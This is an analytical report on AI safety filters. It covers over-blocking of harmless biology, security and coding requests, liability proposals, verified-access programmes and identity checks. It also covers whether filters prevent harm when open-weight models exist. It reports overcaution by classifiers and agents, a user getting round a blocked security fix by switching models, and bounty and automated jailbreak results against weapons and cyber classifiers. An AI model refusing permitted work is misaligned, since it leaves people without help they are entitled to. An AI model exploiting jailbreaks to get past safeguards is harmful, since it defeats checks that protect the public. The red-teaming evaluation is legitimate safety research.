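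Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, concluded that victims need to be able to sue AI companies. Their proposed AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley draws a comparison with toy cars, whose makers parents can already sue if one breaks and injures a child. The bill's twelve endorsers include child-safety groups, the AI company Bria and the American Association for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers and would gain work from the bill. Meanwhile, lawsuits have continued. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit by Charbel Habib, the father of a 15-year-old who died by suicide.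 Habib expects AI to help cure cancer, but asks what purpose a company serves by letting it talk to children.

Liability might turn a filter that misses too much harm into one that blocks too much, as the threshold formula from the previous section shows. Suppose a wrong block does 1 unit of harm to a user and a missed harm does 99 to the public, so that the best threshold for everyone together is 1%. A provider might lose only 0.1 units when it wrongly blocks a user, and 1 unit of reputation when harm gets through. It would then set its threshold at 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, and miss too much. If the law makes it pay the full 99, the threshold drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 99), or about 0.1%, and it blocks too much, because it now pays for harm to the public while users still bear most of the loss from wrong blocks.

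In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan argues for a related reason that negligence is preferable to strict liability, because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. He would still strengthen negligence by letting victims take a case to a jury without first proving a specific lapse if the model behaved much as a human criminal would.

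Ramakrishnan also disagrees with Sharkey about whether liability makes risks more visible. She expects lawsuits to reveal what companies know, as they have with the side effects of drugs. He expects the prospect of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Both effects are plausible, because a lawsuit can force a company to disclose records it already has, but a company that expects to be sued has a reason not to create them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation that applies before release, so that an outside body checks whether developers are looking for risks.

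Opponents doubt that courts can set the limits. Kevin Frazier, whose article Weil was answering, argues that judges lack the technical expertise and that differing state rules would burden smaller developers. Weil replies that the basic principles of negligence are much the same in every state, and that under strict liability a company has no list of precautions to comply with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when developers, app builders and users all contributed to it, a difficulty that neither negligence nor strict liability removes.

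### Users should decide

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on his blog ./techtipsy, the product engineer Herman Õunapuu describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. The agent found a small oversight and a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. An exemption would have required him to wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any special protection against data retention, and Anthropic could still have refused. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model run by a European host, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the result.

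He points out that criminals need no one's approval, because they can use uncensored models. He compares Claude to a kitchen knife, which can also hurt someone but which he can buy without filling in an application. Anthropic would presumably answer that a knife gives nobody expertise they lack, and that the company itself runs the model that does the work. A more accurate classifier might still not have satisfied him, because he objects to having to ask for approval. Proving that a flaw is real can also require writing an exploit for it, which Anthropic deliberately blocks on its strongest generally available model.

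Security professionals made a similar argument in June, after the government's order took Fable 5 offline. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter signed by nearly 150 security leaders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and their main point, as summarised in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), was that losing the model hurt defenders more than attackers. In an interview quoted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris explained that other models could find the same bugs, and often did when simply asked, so attackers using them had no safeguard to bypass.

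The letter opposed a government ban, which would take away the whole model, but did not ask Anthropic to remove its filters, which leave most of the model in place. The signatories still had a low opinion of the filters. According to DIGIT, they said Fable 5's protections were so aggressive on launch day that security professionals joked about them, and added that many of them use other models, including open-source ones, every day to audit software.

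Mike Loukides, a writer at the technology publisher O'Reilly, complains that users cannot know where the limits are. He had set up Claude to read about a dozen well-known technology sites each day and pick out the important articles. After a couple of months it stopped with a security warning, apparently because Claude's own description of one of the sites contained the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". He changed the wording, but the old session kept returning the same error whatever he asked, and would not even save the corrected file. A new session worked. Loukides accepts that no classifier can be perfect and sees some sense in judging a whole conversation. He objects to the rules changing at any time without his knowledge, though the power to change them also lets a provider repair its safeguards.

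Õunapuu and Loukides had little recourse. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken flags and has an appeal form for API requests. But in the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company says these reports help it tune the classifiers and does not promise to decide on the blocked request. A court or licensing office would normally have to give reasons for a refusal, and the person refused could usually challenge the decision.

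Supporters of open-weight models also object to the power that governments and companies hold over hosted ones. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals, but every user of Fable 5 lost access to the model for almost three weeks. TNW's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported that the European Union was pressing for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence and that India was using the episode to speed up plans for its own AI. No government or company could have switched off a copy of the weights on a machine in Brussels or Delhi. In his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, written when Meta was publishing its Llama models, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness would keep a few companies from concentrating power, and that open models could be safer because many people can scrutinise them. Casper and colleagues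 write mostly about the risks of open weights, but they agree that such models allow more open research and testing.

Users and providers share a free-speech interest in opposing some kinds of liability. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the AI LEAD Act could make developers liable for harms including emotional distress and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". It also notes that the extent of AI companies' free-speech protections is legally unsettled. A provider that could be sued over distress would have a reason to avoid upsetting subjects altogether, even with adults who want to discuss them.

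### Do the restrictions keep out competitors?

Õunapuu ends by asking whether Anthropic meant to alarm regulators and so build a "moat" against competitors before selling shares to the public. He offers no evidence of such a plan. If there was one, it backfired in June, when the government acted against Anthropic's own models. Õunapuu also switched to a competing model because of filters on security work, so in his case the filters helped a competitor.

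The charge is much stronger for the restrictions that concern other AI developers. Anthropic limits requests about building frontier language models, and at first hid some of those limits from users. It also tries to detect distillation, the bulk collection of a model's answers to train another model. Both activities could produce a competitor. Simon Willison, an independent programmer and blogger, welcomed the decision to make the hidden limits visible, but wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be far better.

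Anthropic replies that copying a model's abilities also spreads its dangers. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, it said it had found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and that whoever succeeded could release a nearly equal model without suitable safeguards. Anyone who accepts the case for filtering dangerous skills has to take this seriously, because a filter is less useful if an unfiltered copy will soon be available. But the reply applies better to distillation than to ordinary research on language models, much of which copies nothing from Claude. For that category, Anthropic's documentation cites its commercial terms.

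Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic's motives are a mixture of safety and competition. He considers both legitimate, since a company need not help others build a substitute for its product. But he notes that Anthropic presented the limits on AI development as a safety measure even though it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for dangerously accelerating AI progress. If Anthropic would not lift a limit for a competitor whose safeguards were as good as its own, safety alone cannot explain the limit.

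The bereaved families also accuse AI companies of putting profit first, but they think the profit motive makes the safeguards too weak. Both accusations can be true, because a company may gain from keeping a lonely teenager in conversation and also from keeping a rival laboratory out. It could then have a commercial reason to loosen one filter and tighten another.

### People who combine the views

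Until recently, Anthropic's policy was close to one that many critics of broad filters could accept. Its classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked cybersecurity requests. A person can support filters against weapons that could kill thousands and still want the provider to block nothing else. The reasons for supporting those filters are that a single successful attack would do enormous harm and that few people have a legitimate need for the blocked material.

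Anthropic gave two reasons for setting broader limits on biology with Fable 5. It had become more worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. The second reason is harder for supporters of narrow filters to answer. As models get better at routine virology, more of the help they could give towards a weapon looks like ordinary research, so a filter that blocks only questions about weapons catches less of it.

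Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, supports filters but is wary of liability. According to Mowshowitz, he called Fable 5's remaining safeguards crude but basically necessary and good. In his newsletter post *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warns that liability for accidents could bring the software industry's dynamism to a dramatic halt. Software developers have long escaped most such claims because they disclaim responsibility in their contracts and it is hard to prove that a program caused physical harm.

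Raine wants strict filters and legal penalties. He would end all conversations about self-harm between minors and ChatGPT, and have Congress require safety testing. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that he and other parents asked Congress in April 2026 for strict safeguards on chatbots for children. These demands do not conflict with Õunapuu's, since a rule for children need not stop an adult from testing his own server. But such a rule would require the provider to know which users are children, and Õunapuu already resents having to show a passport.

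Loukides asks for better filters and clearer rules because he does not want Claude to help anyone attack unsuspecting victims. Stamos and the other signatories would accept narrow restrictions that are necessary for public safety and set through an open democratic process. Their insistence on a democratic process separates them from Anthropic, even where they might agree on what to block.

### The disputed questions

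Some of these disagreements are about values, such as whether a company should ever stand between an adult and a lawful task. Others depend on facts that evidence could settle, at least in part:

1. How often do hosted services block harmless requests, and does the burden fall lightly on everyone or heavily on a few professions?
2. Does filtering a hosted model prevent harm when an attacker can turn to an open-weight model instead?
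3. Does the risk of lawsuits and penalties lead providers to restrict more, and do those restrictions spread to other subjects and other companies?
4. Do restrictions make users trust a service more, because it seems safer, or less, because they cannot see or predict what it will do?
5. Do users who run into restrictions move to open-weight or self-hosted models, or do they put up with the limits and stay?

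## How often harmless requests are blocked

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters rarely blocked most users but blocked biologists almost every time they asked about their work. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters several times, which has helped most with everyday health questions and ordinary programming. Much professional biology and offensive security work still goes to a weaker model unless the user joins a verified access programme. Users of OpenAI's and Google's products complain of similar mistakes, but their complaints don't show how common these are.

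### Fable 5 at launch

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts a session only once, even if the safeguards trigger many times. The blogger Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a session and a request are nearly the same for someone typing into a chat box, but not for an agent that works for eight hours.

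Independent testers found higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results while the model was offline in June.

| Who measured | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early data | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | 9% |
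| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity | Questions | Nearly 100% |

The Intelligence Index combines ten tests of economically useful work, and most of its fallbacks to another model came on science questions. In Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks with verifiable results, the classifiers labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched models partway through the task.

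The testers asked more science questions than most users do, which probably explains much of the gap between their figures and Anthropic's. They also had no harmful purpose, so their figures are closer to false-positive rates than Anthropic's is. But they may have asked some cybersecurity questions that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

The effect of a block depended on how the user reached the model. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 both with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests and with every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second under the first method, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th under the second.

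The 37.62-point difference comes from questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Users of Anthropic's own apps, which switch models automatically, would still have got good answers. But a developer who had not set up a fallback would have got no answer to more than a third of the questions.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 can lower performance more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, though the second group may have been harder. Over the whole test, Fable 5 with its fallbacks scored 22.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, but the two models were about level on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone.

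Testers had to search a separate log to learn which model they were grading in these tests, because Claude Code didn't record switches between models in its answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days under its retention policy.

### What the average hides

Fable 5's filters blocked nearly every biology and cybersecurity question that Vals AI asked. Yet counting every block as a failure lowered its overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the change in the overall score is a poor measure of the filters' effect in those two fields.

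An average over sessions can hide the problem in the same way. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions, of which 2,000 are about biology. If every biology session and 1% of the others contain a fallback, the total is 2,000 + 980, or about 3% of sessions. The company could truthfully report a rate well under 5% even though its biologists never got a session without a fallback. Fable 5 was close to this situation at launch.

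The hidden limits on AI development, which Anthropic later made visible, were more concentrated still. Willison quotes an Anthropic estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI laboratories may be. The 0.03% average therefore reflects few customers' experience, since most would never encounter the limits and a few would encounter them often.

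### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

Anthropic made the first large correction on August 7, when it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with the one it had retrained on rewritten rules. Before the switch, the company checked that the new version still caught harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic expected the change to help most with biology lessons and everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might cause a symptom. It also expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical work. Requests about molecular design, virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

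The company's reason is that legitimate research can require the same steps as making a weapon. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker can therefore present a dangerous project as drug research.

Anthropic has described the 85% improvement in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by that amount. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* reported the same drop for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if most of the original fallbacks came from such requests. A virologist may have noticed no improvement, except that the fallback model was now Opus 5, which is better than Opus 4.8.

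The classifier that Anthropic added in July, after the government's order, flagged more of programmers' routine work. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. If those safeguards included the July classifier, part of that improvement only reversed the increase in flagging since July.

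Another part came from Anthropic changing its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Requests that the company had previously blocked on purpose no longer counted as violations. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and finding flaws in compiled programs (software without its readable source code) still went to an Opus model.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Anthropic's early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, though most biology research was still off limits. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

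Two successive cuts of 60% would leave roughly 16% of Fable 5's original cybersecurity blocks (0.4 × 0.4). The figure is rough because Anthropic measured the first cut per session in Claude Code and the second across Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and Anthropic has not simply raised the threshold for blocking. The evidence for both the drop in blocks and the robustness of the safeguards comes from Anthropic.

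In Anthropic's own benchmark results, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". paddo adds that none of the 66 tasks concerned cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may account for some of the difference. The comparison is still useful evidence because the same model was run with and without most of the filtering, on work that nobody meant to restrict.

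### Complaints about other models

Anthropic's older models also drew complaints. In April 2026, Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports on the code-sharing site GitHub about policy blocks on apparently harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Register. Users said that Claude Opus 4.7 had refused prompts in Russian and flagged course material for cybersecurity students. Users doing computational work on the structure of proteins and similar molecules also reported blocks. Some users had an exemption for security work, but the API did not recognise it.

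Thirty reports don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, because most people who run into a block never report it and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests went through. The reports are better evidence of the kinds of mistake the classifier makes. A block on Russian text, for example, is hard to explain as a deliberate safety margin.

OpenAI's problem in July is better documented because the company reversed the change that caused it. Its programming agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer called Guardian, a second AI model that follows written instructions to judge whether the agent's actions are safe. On July 9, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for Guardian. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a blog about Codex, Guardian then misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft and the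 routine publishing of software packages as a supply-chain attack. Four days later, OpenAI restored the old instructions. In its release notes, it attributed the problem to a "prompting regression".

The same post lists at least ten GitHub complaints between April and July about a separate Codex classifier, which looks for hacking. When it flags a request, OpenAI may send the request to an older model, or hide the answer and warn the user that the account looks risky. Those who complained included system administrators, developers working for governments, and security teams defending their own networks. The post argues that the classifier reacts to words such as "token" and "payload", which are as common in login code as in attacks. This is an inference from the complaints, and OpenAI has not confirmed it there.

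The evidence that Google blocks harmless requests is almost entirely anecdotal. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog openly critical of AI, collects complaints about an update to the Gemini app in late August. Writers reported that Gemini stopped in the middle of stories that mentioned blood. One user asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, and got a warning about a security risk. Some developers said that Google's AI Studio erased answers halfway through even when they had set the filters to block nothing.

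The post's only statistic is a fall in the app's Google Play rating from 4.66 stars to 3.86. That suggests many people disliked the update, but a rating doesn't measure how often requests are blocked, and annoyed users are more likely to leave a review. The post also cites one user's 26 tests, in which the filters blocked harmless character descriptions and missed explicit images. If that result holds more widely, Google needs a better classifier, not just a different threshold.

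A standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous would allow fairer comparisons. The Artificial Analysis comparison of guardrail models includes such a set, but it tests each filter by itself, while people who use Gemini or ChatGPT use the whole system. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 are more useful to customers because they measure both how often the service blocked a subject and how good the replacement answers were.

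### Verified access to cybersecurity help

Anthropic's verified access programme for security work, the Cyber Verification Program, had a single tier in July and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. In October the company divided it into three tiers and added Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms as they stood in early December.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
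|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

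No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data or any request with stated malicious intent. The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so members' questions about virology go through the same biology classifier as everyone else's.

Individuals who want Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). They must also replace their API keys, the codes that let programs reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require authentication that resists phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

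The security consultant who wants exploit code for a client's web server would need Red Team Access, which is required for penetration testing. It is closed to individuals, so the consultant would have to apply as a firm. A firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. A self-employed consultant with no accreditation or credit would not qualify.

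Even an accredited consultant would then need a second approval to work for clients, because membership covers only work on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks and on client services within about another week. If it meets both targets, the consultant would wait about three weeks, which may be longer than the job itself.

Other customers are ineligible because of how they use Claude. Users on the free plan cannot join the programme, and companies cannot get approval for security products in which their own customers prompt the model. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can join only if they have an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flags that the programme normally requires. In October, Anthropic added that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence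 agencies or police. It also considers the risk that a government could force an applicant to hand over its access.

Anthropic has relaxed its data retention rules for members. In April, the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible. By July, they could join through a separate workspace where Anthropic kept their data. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can now keep it for internal work. Most other members must let Anthropic retain their prompts and answers.

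Anthropic's target waiting time for applicants was two business days in July and seven in October, and by December it depended on the tier. The company admits that it is missing the target for Red Team Access because of high demand. None of its pages on the programme gives the number of applicants or the share it approves. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the July version of the rules, said that Anthropic would sometimes decline eligible applicants and that approved users might still run into blocks.

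OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, applicants must verify their identity, turn on OpenAI's strictest account security and show that they work in security. In return, OpenAI makes the hacking classifier less sensitive for them and stops moving their security work to an older model. They also get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive about defensive work.

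According to the post, users reported waiting weeks for a decision, and each member of a team had to apply separately. Membership did not change Guardian, so the July update could still have caused problems for approved users. One applicant complained that false positives had blocked the verification process. These accounts all come from one blog and the complaints it cites, so they show that such problems can occur but not how often.

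### Verified access for biologists

Biologists waited longer for access than security professionals. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers would get access to the unfiltered biology abilities "in the coming weeks". In August, life-science research was still blocked in the most capable model. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Claude accelerates protein design*, which presented results the company had obtained partly with Mythos.

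By September 1, twelve weeks after the launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Participants get Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, and the other filters stay in place. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, and the consultancy IntuitionLabs described the biology programme as invite-only. By November, organisations could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic has called the programme "recently expanded", but the announcement's description of who can apply doesn't include the number of researchers enrolled.

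A biologist without access to Mythos 5.1 may lose a good deal. When Anthropic asked the model to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs, nearly half of the designs worked in outside laboratories. The company puts the usual rate at 10–15%. A scientist without access can still use Opus 5, so the loss is the difference between the two models, which those figures don't measure. But having to use Opus 5 instead could matter a great deal to a drug company, even though it hardly matters for a question about a blood test.

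### The argument over identity checks

Herman Õunapuu wrote on ./techtipsy that Claude Code had interrupted a one-line fix. The block looks like an ordinary false positive. Under Anthropic's rules, he should not have needed approval for the fix, because the Defense Access programme is not meant for everyday secure development. But he also wants to check whether published attack code would work against his service, and he probably would need Defense Access for that. He objected to the wait for approval, for which the target was two days by early December, and was sarcastic about the chance that Anthropic would keep his passport safe.

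Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April, TechRadar reported in *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. Checks also happen outside the verification programmes, and the company has not fully explained what can trigger them. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it uses the checks to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. An outside firm, Persona, carries out the checks.

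On the same help page, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, but its privacy policy appears to allow somewhat more. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* lists account administration among the permitted uses and adds that the company may store a template of the user's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Users can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password, so Õunapuu's worry is reasonable even if Anthropic intends to keep its promise.

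The case for identity checks is strongest for requests such as exploit code, where a classifier can't tell a hired security tester from a thief. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the market research firm Forrester expects the checks to deter hackers and make it easier to connect suspicious activity to one user. The checks should also make it harder for banned users to return under another name.

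A passport doesn't show what its owner intends to do, however, and a criminal may use a stolen one or pay somebody else to apply. So for Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of real security work. Individuals applying for Defense Access must describe their work but need no accreditation, so that tier relies more on the identity check. It is the tier for people like Õunapuu, who mostly want to protect something they own.

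Forrester expects the checks to frustrate some users and drive others away, and thinks Anthropic will have to defend the fairness of its appeals. Under the December rules, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

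## Whether filtering prevents harm when open models exist

A filter on a hosted model prevents harm only if it stops the dangerous request and the attacker can't get equally good help elsewhere. Suppose the filter stops a share s of harmful attempts, the model's help would lead to damage H on average, and the attacker's best alternative would lead to damage A. For each attempt, the filter then prevents

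s × (H − A)

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests (s), and that these requests would lead to 100 units of damage if the hosted model answered them all (H). If the same users would cause 40 units with the alternative (A), the filter prevents 95% of the 60-unit difference, or 57 units. If they would cause 100 units with the alternative, it prevents none. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, gives a rough estimate of s. Comparisons between hosted and open-weight models help to estimate H − A.

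### Does the filter stop the request?

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's weapons classifiers through a bounty programme for outside testers. Each tester looked for a single method that would make Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

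The final 2026 system withstood most of about 198,000 attempts to get past it, which took testers an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions. In 695,000 attempts against the rebuilt 2025 design, they had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, including four methods that worked on all eight questions.

Testers found one vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 attempts, which gives only a rough estimate of the rate. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and if attempts were independent, they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The final system is therefore probably harder to break than the 2025 design, but the numbers are too small to show that it improves on the two intermediate designs.

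Experts can also do better than bounty hunters. Expert testers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other, on a test where guessing earns about 25%. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

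Those tests covered only weapons. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty on its cybersecurity filters had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red teams had also failed to find one for long agentic tasks, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreaks. An attacker who copies a public jailbreak is therefore unlikely to succeed, but one who works at the model over a long session may have better odds.

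Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. At the end of June, Anthropic said it still knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. It also said that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

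Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, gave a less favorable assessment after an automated campaign of attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The campaign made hundreds of thousands of attempts using 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". But the ten categories include many harms that Fable 5's strictest classifiers don't cover, so this conclusion doesn't show how often those classifiers fail.

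### Could the attacker get the same help elsewhere?

Amazon's report on getting Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities led to the government's June order. Anthropic tried the same work on other models, which allows a rare direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

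In this case, H − A was close to zero, because someone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could have got the same results without defeating a classifier. Anthropic's new classifier stops Amazon's technique almost every time, but a high s prevents little harm when the alternative is just as good. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this. A jailbreak scores low on "capability gain", one of the scale's four criteria, if weaker, widely available models can do the same.

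The comparison warrants some caution. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted its models back on sale, and it did not explain in its announcement how it prompted the other models. Confirming a flaw whose location is known is also easier than finding it in a large program, so an attacker using Kimi without knowing where to look might have found fewer of the flaws.

Even if correct, the result covers only a few flaws and one demonstration. Amazon's technique reached tasks in the safety margin but not the skills the margin is meant to protect, and the strongest models were far ahead on those skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack.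 CAISI ran the hosted models with their outside filters switched off.

| Model | ExploitBench (building exploits) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 91.4% |

An attacker who had to use GLM-5.2 in June would have had much less help with exploits than one with unfiltered access to Mythos Preview. Filtering help with exploits could therefore prevent harm, even though the filter on Amazon's technique probably prevented very little.

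Fable 5's launch classifiers blocked more than a third of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. A week later, anyone could download a model that scored 91% on it, so blocking those questions can have prevented almost no harm.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates of the gap are based on the date when a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. The newest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counted only publicly available models, so the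 gap to laboratories' private models may be longer.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) averaged the lag over the first months of this year, using the research group Epoch AI's own index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an estimate from October 2025.

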